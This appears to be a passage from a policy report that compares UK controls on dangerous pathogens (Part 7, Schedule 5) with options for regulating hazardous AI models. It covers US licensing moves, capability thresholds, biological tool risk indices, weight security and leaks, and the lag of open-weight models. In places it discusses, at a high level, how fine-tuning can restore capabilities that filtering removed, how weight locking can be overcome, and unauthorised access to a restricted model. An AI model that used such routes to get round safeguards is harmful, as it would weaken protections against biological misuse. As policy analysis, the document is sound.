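The United States has tried something between notification and licensing for AI, though mainly out of concern about hacking. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology would not be covered. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Formally, the framework is weaker than Part 7, because developers need not tell the government anything.

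Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Brennan Center (2026) called this a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. If so, the rule was about users but the host had to apply it, as the occupier has to apply a Part 7 exclusion. A laboratory that had to keep out foreign nationals could check its staff's passports in an afternoon. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so Americans lost access too. Both models became available again on 1 July.

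The government's legal authority was doubtful. The law and policy site Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully impose mandatory licensing unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether export rules fitted the case. The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the result the worst version of licensing because it came after release and was not based on an agreed threshold.

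The episode seems to have made other developers more cooperative. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing.

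That is fair as a description of what happened to GPT-5.6, which waited for an approval. The overall arrangement looks more like Part 7, in that the developer tells the state what it is planning and the state can step in. In both countries, institutions do more than the formal rules demand because officials have power over them. British laboratories can at least read the Act that gives officials that power, and can appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent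 assessments.)

The newest step is an accord between the US administration and leading AI companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

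### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI before the US Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a true licensing bill because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three to Part 7 because it sets no binding federal safety standards but keeps the power to block. An earlier version relied on independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's July summary, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

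The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is harder to classify. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, which is close to the control over development that Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release, but a model that met the standards could apparently be released if the Secretary did nothing. The Secretary's power is therefore a veto in form, though a developer would probably find the Act more demanding than MONITOR's licence. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

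A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Congressman Ted Lieu announced it in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The requirement resembles the security directions that British police can give to laboratories. The bill would not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

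As their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, these bills all put the duties on developers, and none would require users to seek permission. British legislators who wanted to control who can use biological models could therefore borrow little from them beyond the power to block a release. The June ban is a closer precedent, and it suggests that a host needs to know who its users are before the government orders it to exclude some of them.

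## Listing the hazard: named organisms and model capabilities

Before a state can order a host to deny a person access to a dangerous model, it must specify which models are dangerous. For laboratories, Part 7 relies on a list of named pathogens and toxins in Schedule 5. The UK government's published version has 82 entries: 46 viruses, 23 bacteria and 13 toxins. A laboratory manager can read it in a few minutes and know whether the law applies.

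### How an organism gets onto the list

Under the UK government's current text of section 58, the Secretary of State can change Schedule 5 by order. Adding a pathogen or toxin requires the Secretary of State to be satisfied that terrorists could use it to endanger life or seriously harm human health, but removing one does not. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft of any such order.

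A great many microbes pass the terrorism test because they could endanger life in the wrong hands, so officials and scientists decide which ones to list. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Schedule 5 to the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security* (2007) describes the 2001 list as a "classical" set of agents from state weapons programmes. The list came from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls. A committee called the Salisbury Group, which included the Health and Safety Executive, the Porton Down defence laboratory and the Security Service, then ranked the pathogens that UK facilities handled.

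The group used seven criteria. They covered how vulnerable the UK population is, how infectious the pathogen is through air, food or water, and whether it spreads between people. The others were the available countermeasures, the severity of the illness, survival in the environment, and how easy the pathogen is to grow and store. A few clinicians reviewed the pathogens separately and broadly agreed with the group. Even so, the Home Office conceded that such a ranking is "not a precise science", because information on some pathogens was limited or contradictory. (The same memorandum records that ministers had not yet needed to exclude anyone or order any disposal, which answers that question for the regime's first four years or so.)

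The 2007 changes, including the order on animal pathogens, raised the number of controlled agents from 47 to 103, according to a Times report quoted in Police Professional's *Deadly virus stocks to be kept under stricter security*. Schedule 5 has changed only once since then, in 2012, when ministers added SARS coronavirus and removed four organisms.

### Why a name works for an organism

A species name makes a good legal test because it identifies the danger. Plague bacteria are much the same wherever they are held, so nobody has to assess afresh how dangerous they are. Holders usually know which organism they have because they ordered or grew it on purpose, and a laboratory can settle any dispute by sequencing a sample.

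Some entries are less clear. "Influenza viruses (pandemic strains)" describes how a virus behaves. The expert review behind the 2012 changes favoured sorting those strains by their threat to health, but the entry's wording has not changed. It is also unclear whether "SARS Coronavirus" includes the virus that causes Covid-19, which biologists place in the same species.

Notes to Schedule 5 also extend what each name covers. Since 2007 a reference to a microbe has included genetically modified versions that can still cause serious harm, and any DNA or RNA from it that can produce an infectious form. It also includes any sequence from the microbe that would make another organism more harmful. That amounts to a capability test, because applying it requires knowing what the sequence does. The University of York's *Anti-terrorism controls on pathogens and toxins* still gives what looks like the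 older wording, which covered any sequence "associated with the pathogenicity of the micro-organism". The newer wording is more precise, because a gene can be associated with disease without being dangerous by itself. But it still seems to cover only physical material, so a computer file containing the design of a virus would fall outside Schedule 5 until somebody made the molecule.

*The Security of Pathogens and Toxins (Exceptions to Dangerous Substances) Regulations 2002* (2002) exempts small quantities of toxins. The limit of 5 milligrams applies to each toxin in each secure part of a building, so four separately secured rooms could hold 20 milligrams of ricin between them without any notice to the Home Office. Live pathogens have no minimum quantity, presumably because a tiny sample can be grown into a large one. Model weights are similar, since one copy can be used to make any number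 of others.

### What a model's name leaves out

A list of model names would be easy to write but would soon become misleading. A company can update a hosted model several times without renaming it. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune them, and the result may be much better at one task than the original but have the same name, or a new one that isn't on the list.

A model's abilities also depend on which tools it can use. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that the risk from a biological tool changes fundamentally when someone connects it to a general-purpose AI that can plan. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange predicts that people will soon routinely use agents that run a suite of such tools. It might be that none of those tools would deserve listing on its own.

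*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. That figure measures how often the product declines to answer, not what the model could explain if it answered. The anthrax bacterium stays on Schedule 5 however securely it is stored. Refusals should probably not keep a model off a list either, at least where users can remove them.

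A general model also can't be divided into safe and dangerous parts, whereas a university can destroy its anthrax cultures and keep its yeast. The same weights that help a student understand why a vaccine experiment failed might help someone who intends harm, and people also use them to write code and translate letters. If the state lists the whole model, the controls cover all of these uses.

### Counting computation

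If listing models by name doesn't work, a law could describe the models it covers. The simplest description uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) regard the revocation as a material weakening of American policy on AI and biosecurity in their short hackathon paper, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*.

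Compute is a convenient criterion for a legislator because the developer knows the figure before training ends, so the duty can start before anyone has the finished model. Officials also don't have to test what the model knows about pathogens such as anthrax. But compute measures the effort that went into training, not how dangerous the model is. Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest computing resources and open data, so a high threshold misses them. A low one would catch large models that only predict whether a protein will survive heating. Training methods also improve, so a fixed figure lets through more capable models each year. Compute is therefore better for deciding which models a regulator should test than which ones to list.

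### Measuring what a model can do

Testing assesses a model's hazard more directly. An evaluator sets the model biological tasks, and the law applies if the model scores above a stated level. The UK's AI Security Institute has relevant experience because it already evaluates leading models for chemical and biological risks.

Companies have written thresholds of this kind into their own safety frameworks, but few would work as law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and several companies measured risk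 relative to their competitors, so all their standards could fall together.

Legislators have started to rely on developers' frameworks anyway. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. An occupier under Part 7 can tell that the controls cover ricin because the law names it.

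Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do. Vague drafting can be fixed, but specifying the test conditions is harder. A statute would have to settle whether evaluators switch off the model's refusals, which tools they connect, how skilled they are and how long they keep trying. Two honest teams that chose differently could disagree about whether the same model meets the legal threshold. If the tests are private, as Anderson-Samways and Acharya favour, a developer also can't work out whether the law applies until the regulator tells it.

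### Scoring biological tools

The Global Risk Index, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published in September 2025, is the most systematic attempt so far to rank biological AI tools by danger. According to Zakaria, who works at RAND Europe, the researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. They found 1,131 tools, of which 890 came from a literature search, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from targeted searching. They narrowed these to 367 that might be at the frontier, and then to 57 for close assessment, chosen to cover a range of tasks and designs.

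RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* scores each of the 57 tools for capabilities relevant to misuse and for maturity and availability, then combines the scores into a colour rating. Thirteen tools (23%) were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 (26%) amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case. The other 29 (51%) needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source.

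The 23% applies to tools that the researchers picked for being advanced, so it can't be generalised to all biological tools. The open-source figure is also hard to interpret, because availability was part of the score and openness may have helped put some of those eight tools in the red category. A separate result avoids this problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that puts the total at 1,107 tools, reports that in the index, a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities did not correlate with its accessibility. Developers did not seem to be holding back the more dangerous tools. Bengio and colleagues cite another survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

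The index was meant to help governments set priorities and would need changes before it could serve as a legal list. Because availability counts towards the score, a dangerous tool could score lower once its developer restricted access, and might then drop off the list that required the restriction. A legal list should score capability alone, much as Schedule 5 does.

The published index doesn't name the 57 tools either. Manlangit and colleagues think this was deliberate, since the names could guide someone who wanted to misuse the tools. A legal list has to be public, because people must be able to find out whether they are committing a crime. The Home Office therefore publishes Schedule 5, though it keeps its security standards secret. Naming a hosted tool does little harm if the host checks its users, but naming an open one shows people who would misuse it which file to download.

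Finding every tool is also hard. Manlangit and colleagues built a list of protein engineering models from public databases. A specialist database included several members of one well-known family of models, while a general one included only the original. Another widely used protein tool was missing altogether.

### Four levels of risk

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposes that developers themselves rate the tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out four levels, each with an example.

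| Level | Misuse-relevant capability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules |
| 2 | Low | A general model trained on a wide range of protein or genome sequences, which nobody has validated by experiment |
| 3 | Medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses |
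| 4 | High | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do |

A tool's level helps determine who may use it and in what form. Three things can raise a tool's level: new experimental data, an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and an ability to work across many organisms. The examples make the scheme much easier to apply than a phrase like "severe risk", and a developer can use it before training begins. Carter and Butchello acknowledge, though, that nobody has established best practice for assigning the levels. They suggest that developers work with biosecurity experts where possible, but many developers have no access to any. A developer who wants to publish openly also has a reason to choose level 1.

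### Three hard cases

A general-purpose frontier model would almost certainly exceed the EU's compute figure, but so would rivals with weaker biological capabilities, so the figure doesn't distinguish between them. The risk index and NTI's levels are for biological tools and don't fit general-purpose models well, which leaves capability testing. Testing can work here because few companies make such models and each can submit a version before release.

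Listing a model would also cover much that is not hazardous. Schedule 5 excludes any part of a toxin that is not itself toxic, and Parliament could similarly list only the version of a model that answers high-risk biology questions, leaving out the filtered version that the public uses. Ordinary users would then notice no change. However, this distinction would be only as reliable as the filter, and it would no longer work once the model's weights were public.

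Evo 2 is a genome model whose training data excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. It took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, well above the revoked American threshold for biology and below the EU's general one, and the exclusion makes no difference to either threshold. The released model would probably do poorly on a test of its ability to design human viruses. But its weights are public, so somebody could try to restore the missing knowledge by further training. A regulator would have to decide whether to test the model as released or as an expert might alter it.

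On NTI's scale such a model seems to belong at level 2, as a broad model without experimental validation. Zakaria describes researchers who used generative models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made the viruses and showed that they killed *E. coli*. These viruses don't infect people, but a successful experiment of this kind supplies the missing validation, so a paper published by somebody else could move a model up a level without any change to the model itself. Nothing on Schedule 5 changes in quite this way, although scientists do sometimes learn that a microbe is more dangerous than they thought.

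The hardest case is a fine-tuned copy of an unlisted model. Suppose a small laboratory downloads a harmless protein model and, with very little extra computation, trains it further on its own measurements of how mutations affect a dangerous virus. The result might belong at level 4, but no database includes it because it is a week old and exists on only one computer. The notes to Schedule 5 cover modified organisms by tracing them to a listed microbe or a sequence taken from one. That method would not cover the fine-tuned model, because its parent model is unlisted.

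A law could avoid this problem by listing an activity, such as training a model on certain data, and requiring anyone who does it to notify the state. A laboratory would know that it had trained a model on that data, even if it had no idea how capable the model was. Someone who blended two public models out of curiosity and never tested the result would know even less, and might well have a reasonable excuse under an offence like the one in Part 7.

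### How fast the list must change, and who could change it

The Health Protection Agency led the review behind the 2012 changes, which recommended checking Schedule 5 every two years, according to the Home Office's consultation paper, but ministers have changed the list twice in 25 years. A modification order added SARS coronavirus from 1 October 2012, nine years after the SARS outbreak. The delay probably did little damage, because only one UK laboratory held the virus and that laboratory was already following the rules for other organisms.

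A list of AI models would need updating faster than Schedule 5 has been. Laboratories had known about the 2012 changes for over 18 months when ministers brought the order to Parliament, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Schedule 5 to the Anti-Terrorism, Crime and Security* (2012). Zakaria reports that most of the 57 tools in the risk index had appeared within the 18 months before the research. A list updated as slowly as Schedule 5 would therefore have missed most of these tools while officials were still consulting.

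Britain has a quicker procedure for another list of microbes. Under rules that protect workers, an expert committee prepares a classification of biological agents and the regulator approves it. The latest edition took effect on 24 March 2026 (HSE, 2026). RAND is building an even faster system, an observatory that will automatically search for new biological tools and screen them with a language model before experts assess them. A regulator could use it to decide which tools to examine next.

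It would probably be best for Parliament to set the level of ability and the testing conditions, and for a regulator to name the models that meet them. The test would have to refer to uplift. Copying the terrorism test from section 58 would not be enough, since a terrorist could use almost any general model, or a search engine, in preparing an attack. Developers would also need a right of appeal against listing, which Part 7 does not provide. Listing the plague bacterium harms no one's business because nobody owns it, but a company whose model is listed may lose customers to a rival that the regulator has not reached yet.

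Models would also have to come off the list quickly. The Home Office warned that leaving low-risk organisms on Schedule 5 could undermine the law's credibility and lead people to ignore it. It proposed removing four organisms partly because they were widespread in nature, and the same argument seems to apply to any model that thousands of people have downloaded. The anthrax bacterium remains on the list even though it lives in soil, because finding and isolating a dangerous strain takes skill. A downloaded model needs no such work and every copy is as good as the original, so listing a model achieves very little once enough people have it.

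## Custody: holding a pathogen in a laboratory and a model on a server

A list of dangerous things is useful only if someone has custody of them. A holder has custody if it knows where every copy is, can keep other people away from them, can notice a loss, and can destroy what it holds. Part 7 largely assumes that holders meet these conditions. An occupier can't say who has access to a culture it has forgotten about, and a disposal order achieves little if someone else has a second vial.

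A company has the most control over a model when it runs the model on its own machines, less when it lends the weights to a university, and the least when it puts them on a public website.

| | Freezer stock | Hosted model | Weights lent to a university | Weights on a public site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where every copy is | Mostly, if the inventory is right | Mostly, if the company limits copying | Knows the borrower, but not what the borrower has copied | No |
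| Can keep others out | Yes | Yes, except perhaps the best state hackers | Only through the borrower | No |
| Can notice a loss | Often not | Only from logs and network traffic | Rarely, until a copy turns up online | Nothing to notice, since anyone may take a copy |
| Can destroy it | Yes | Yes | Can demand deletion but hardly check it | No |

### Pathogens copy themselves too

Even laboratories do not have perfect custody of pathogens. In July 2014, staff clearing a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found vials of smallpox virus dating from the 1950s, although international agreement allows only two laboratories, both elsewhere, to keep the virus. Theft is also hard to notice, because someone can take a trace of a culture, leaving the vial looking unchanged, and grow more. The FBI spent years tracing the anthrax in the 2001 letters to a flask at a US Army laboratory,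 and a National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

Pathogens can be copied, although people sometimes say that only models can. Bacteria and viruses reproduce, and most of those on Schedule 5 also occur in nature, where no occupier is responsible for them. A skilled laboratory can sometimes make a virus from its published sequence, as American researchers did with poliovirus in 2002. Bengio and colleagues think that synthetic DNA is probably the most straightforward way to create a modified pathogen, and note that it removes the need for infectious source material. Securing existing stocks does not block that route, which is why governments are interested in synthesis screening.

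Toxins don't reproduce, but people can also obtain them without taking them from a laboratory. The terms of reference for the *Southport Inquiry* (2025) record that an attacker with a knife murdered three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance club on 29 July 2024. He had also made ricin, which is on Schedule 5, and he pleaded guilty to producing it in January 2025. Sir Adrian Fulford, the inquiry's chair, published its first report on 13 April 2026 (Landmark Chambers, *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 Report Published*, 2026). The report's contents page lists the attacker's purchases and his "production of a crude preparation of ricin". Fulford found that the agencies dealing with him did not know he was collecting weapons and the ingredients for a poison (Newswav, *Southport attack ‘could and should have been prevented’, inquiry finds*). Prevent, the government's anti-terrorism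 programme, had received three referrals about him and closed them.

No laboratory lost any ricin in this case, and the police had no notified premises to inspect. Part 7's controls on laboratory stocks have therefore never covered every route to a listed substance, yet few people conclude that universities should leave their stocks unsecured. This weakens the objection that controlling models is pointless if a determined person can get round the controls.

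However, once someone leaks a model's weights, everyone after them can get a copy without having to get round the controls, whereas each person who wants a controlled pathogen has to get round Part 7 for themselves.

### What a copy costs

Copying a model is far cheaper than creating one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

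A model is also quick to copy. According to RAND, the largest models at the time were terabytes in size. Sending one terabyte to any country over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and the copy works as well as the original. Growing a virus takes days and requires living cells and expertise, and someone then has to carry it to its destination.

Biological AI tools are much smaller than frontier models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models released since September 2024, lists Evo 2 as one of the largest, with 40 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 80 gigabytes. Most of the others have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters and would fit on a phone.

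A rival may not need the weights of a small tool. Carter and Butchello point out that a competent user with a model's code and training data can produce one that performs equally well, given enough computing power. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, estimated that training RoseTTAFold, then a leading program for predicting protein structures, would cost about $10,000. Securing the weights of such a cheap tool while publishing its code and data would achieve very little.

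The other large difference is that a model is harder to recall. The police may recover a stolen culture, or it may die because the thief stored it badly. A file doesn't decay, and deleting one copy leaves the others intact. A contagious virus spreading through a population is also beyond recall, but only after someone has released it, whereas a model can be beyond recall while no one who has it is dangerous yet.

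### How well companies guard their weights

RAND's five security levels, which draw on interviews with 32 experts, have become the usual way to describe how well a company protects a model. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops most opportunistic professionals. Level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, while level 4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 might stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible.

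The first custody requirement appears at level 2, where a company must keep every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of control. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common.

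Bengio and colleagues report that some developers commit to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly level 3, while others make no public commitment. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Outsiders cannot easily check a promise to defend against a type of attacker. The Part 7 security standards for laboratories are secret, but a police adviser has usually visited the room where the pathogen is held.

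Level 3 might be enough for a law with the purpose of Part 7. RAND includes well-resourced terrorist organisations among the attackers that level 3 covers. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself, and a state that wanted biological weapons would have its own scientists. The theft most relevant to bioterrorism is one that ends with the weights on a public website, which either an angry employee or a spy could bring about.

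Work on level 5 has started anyway, mainly because of fears that a state might steal a model able to do AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what level 5 would require. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The non-profit task force that published it wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

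Under the draft, the weights would stay in "enclaves", each inside a single building, where only approved code could run. Staff would need the highest of five clearance levels to enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and would have to work in pairs. A police adviser who inspects laboratories would recognise much of this, and a power to direct security measures, like the one in section 62, would suit these arrangements well. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff thoroughly enough without government help.

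The draft also calls for a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, so that the weights can't get out even if every other defence fails. This works because frontier models are so large. Under a limit of ten gigabytes a day, a one-terabyte model would take 100 days to leak, but a protein model with a billion parameters, at roughly two gigabytes, would take about five hours. Even for large models, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

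Extreme security also conflicts with hosting a model for outside users. The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe has no outside connection and is for models that a company uses internally, so biologists elsewhere could not query them. RAND likewise exempted models in public use from complete isolation, and said that serving customers at level 5 needed more research. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that would use one-way data links and could be built with proven technology. But the design allows only limited connectivity and fixed software, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

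As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A company with poor logs might therefore miss a theft, and companies might not disclose the thefts they detect.

Outsiders have reached a restricted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected testers because of its hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), members of a private online forum gained access on the day the company announced the test and kept using the model regularly. They reportedly did not use it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating. The company had failed to keep people out and may not have noticed, but it was in a better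 position than a laboratory that had lost a vial, because it still had the weights and could close the accounts.

Companies also have to protect what their staff know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a brief conversation. Laboratories have the same problem, since a microbiologist who leaves takes years of practical skill with them, and Part 7 has no controls on this.

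### Weights on loan

Some developers restrict who can download a model's weights. Carter and Butchello describe how Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but allows only users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation to download the weights. For more dangerous tools, they suggest a licence that forbids users to share the weights further, preferably with a real signature instead of a ticked box. No standard licence of this kind exists yet.

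Lending AI models has a poor security record. In 2024 RAND counted one leak of a leading model, or arguably two. Both happened after the developer lent the model to outsiders, and neither required anyone to break into the developer's systems. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them in early 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

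The risk of a leak grows with the number of institutions that hold a copy of the model. If 100 universities each have a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and those chances are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one leak that year. The same arithmetic applies to 100 laboratories that each have a 1% chance of losing a vial, but the likely result there is one missing vial, whereas a single leaked file can be copied for everyone who wants the model.

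Parliament could still regulate loans of model weights. A laboratory that receives a listed pathogen from another becomes an occupier with its own duties, and the law could treat a borrower of weights in the same way. The lender could also hide a different mark in each copy so that a leaked copy could be traced to its borrower, although *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that later changes to the model can weaken or remove such marks.

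Often, the safer choice would be not to lend the weights at all. Carter and Butchello suggest that researchers could work with them on protected machines that don't allow downloads. Some hosted services already let users train a model further on their own data without handing over the weights. Hosted access would meet many of the needs for which scientists now request a copy, but anyone who wants to rebuild the model's internal structure, or keep using the model after the host closes, needs the file.

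### What survives on a downloaded model

Model weights posted on a public site meet none of the tests of custody. Bengio and colleagues think that taking the file down is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but it doesn't remove existing copies. The developer also can't fix a fault in those copies, whereas whoever hosts a model on a server can correct it for every user at once.

Whether the danger also spreads depends on how many built-in safeguards remain, since users can remove some. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that every safeguard it discusses becomes unenforceable once the weights are open. This is plainly right for monitoring and closing accounts, which need a host, but a little too strong for safeguards that change what the model knows.

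The main safeguard of that type is data filtering, which means leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Users can't get a model to reveal something it has never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against later harmful training as defences that developers add afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. OpenAI used such techniques on the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It then tried to make them dangerous through further training, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. This result is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the models' own limits, and a more capable model might exceed the threshold.

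The evidence on biological tools is less comforting. Other researchers trained Evo 2 further on human viruses and recovered a modest part of the ability that filtering its training data had removed. Researchers have also tested "weight locking", which alters a model's weights so that further training works badly. It made standard training methods less effective, but attackers who understood the lock recovered some of the ability. These techniques raise the skill and effort that misuse requires, which may be enough to stop a novice. They do not restore custody, because the developer can't see who is trying to get around them or how far they have got.

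Most biological AI tools have no safeguards to remove. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey in which 3% of 375 tools had any, and this appears to be an earlier survey by Epoch AI. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov wrote that the collection covered more than 360 models and that fewer than 3% had safeguards, though the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

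Epoch AI's newer survey, which is three times as large, found safeguards in nearly the same share of models, 3.2%. The share was 95% among leading general language models and 1.4% among all the others. These percentages imply that only about 17 specialised models had any safeguards, and that about six of those filtered their training data.

Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the information from published papers, and checked by hand every model that seemed to have safeguards. It will therefore have caught most models wrongly recorded as having safeguards, but may have missed some that do have them. Many of the tools are harmless and need no safeguards. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that a catalogue can record whether a model's weights are available but can't necessarily show what the model can do. The surveys don't show how many dangerous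 tools lack safeguards, but they do show that most developers of biological tools don't routinely add them. A law that relied on developers doing so would first have to establish the practice.

### How long a gate would hold

Restricting access to a hosted model stops working once anyone can download an equally good one. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). In October, Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

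Suppose a company releases a hosted model on 1 January 2027 and checks its users from the first day. An open model of equal ability would arrive around the beginning of April on Raschka's figure, or some time in July on Epoch AI's. Any delay in starting the checks would shorten the time they restrict access to that level of ability. If officials took two months to list the model, the checks would do so for one month on the shorter estimate and four or five on the longer. If listing took 18 months, about the pace of the 2012 changes to Schedule 5, the open model would already have been available for 11 to 15 months. Even the 30-day wait for new staff under Part 7 would take up a third of the shorter period.

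Each new model would restart the delay before the public gets the same abilities, so a permanent scheme would keep vetted users a few months ahead of everybody else but would not keep any particular ability from the public for good. The value of the delay depends on how people use it. A few months might be long enough to test DNA screening software against a new model's designs, but probably not to develop and approve a vaccine.

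A company could keep its access controls effective for longer by limiting its strongest model to vetted users before any general release, because Raschka measures the lag of open-weight models from closed models that are already public. Governments could do less to extend that period. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed models, so even if every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, the lag would only double, to about six months.

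Neither figure measures biological ability specifically, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. It would be longer if the developers of open models filtered material on pathogens out of their training data, since their models could then match closed ones in general ability and still be worse at virology. But all the leading open developers would have to do this, because people could use a single unfiltered model to get around the access controls on closed ones.

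SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has built an index of biological capability using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. It covers nine companies' models over more than three years. An index like this could give a better measure of how far open models trail closed ones in biology, but no such figure seems to be public yet. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open models were about a year behind in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Raschka's figure comes from a different index, so the two results don't prove that the lag has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

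Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing its weights. Six months later, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy. This case gives a rough idea of how soon an open equivalent of a specialised tool can follow when the original's weights are withheld, though AlphaFold 3 predicts molecular structures and is not especially dangerous.

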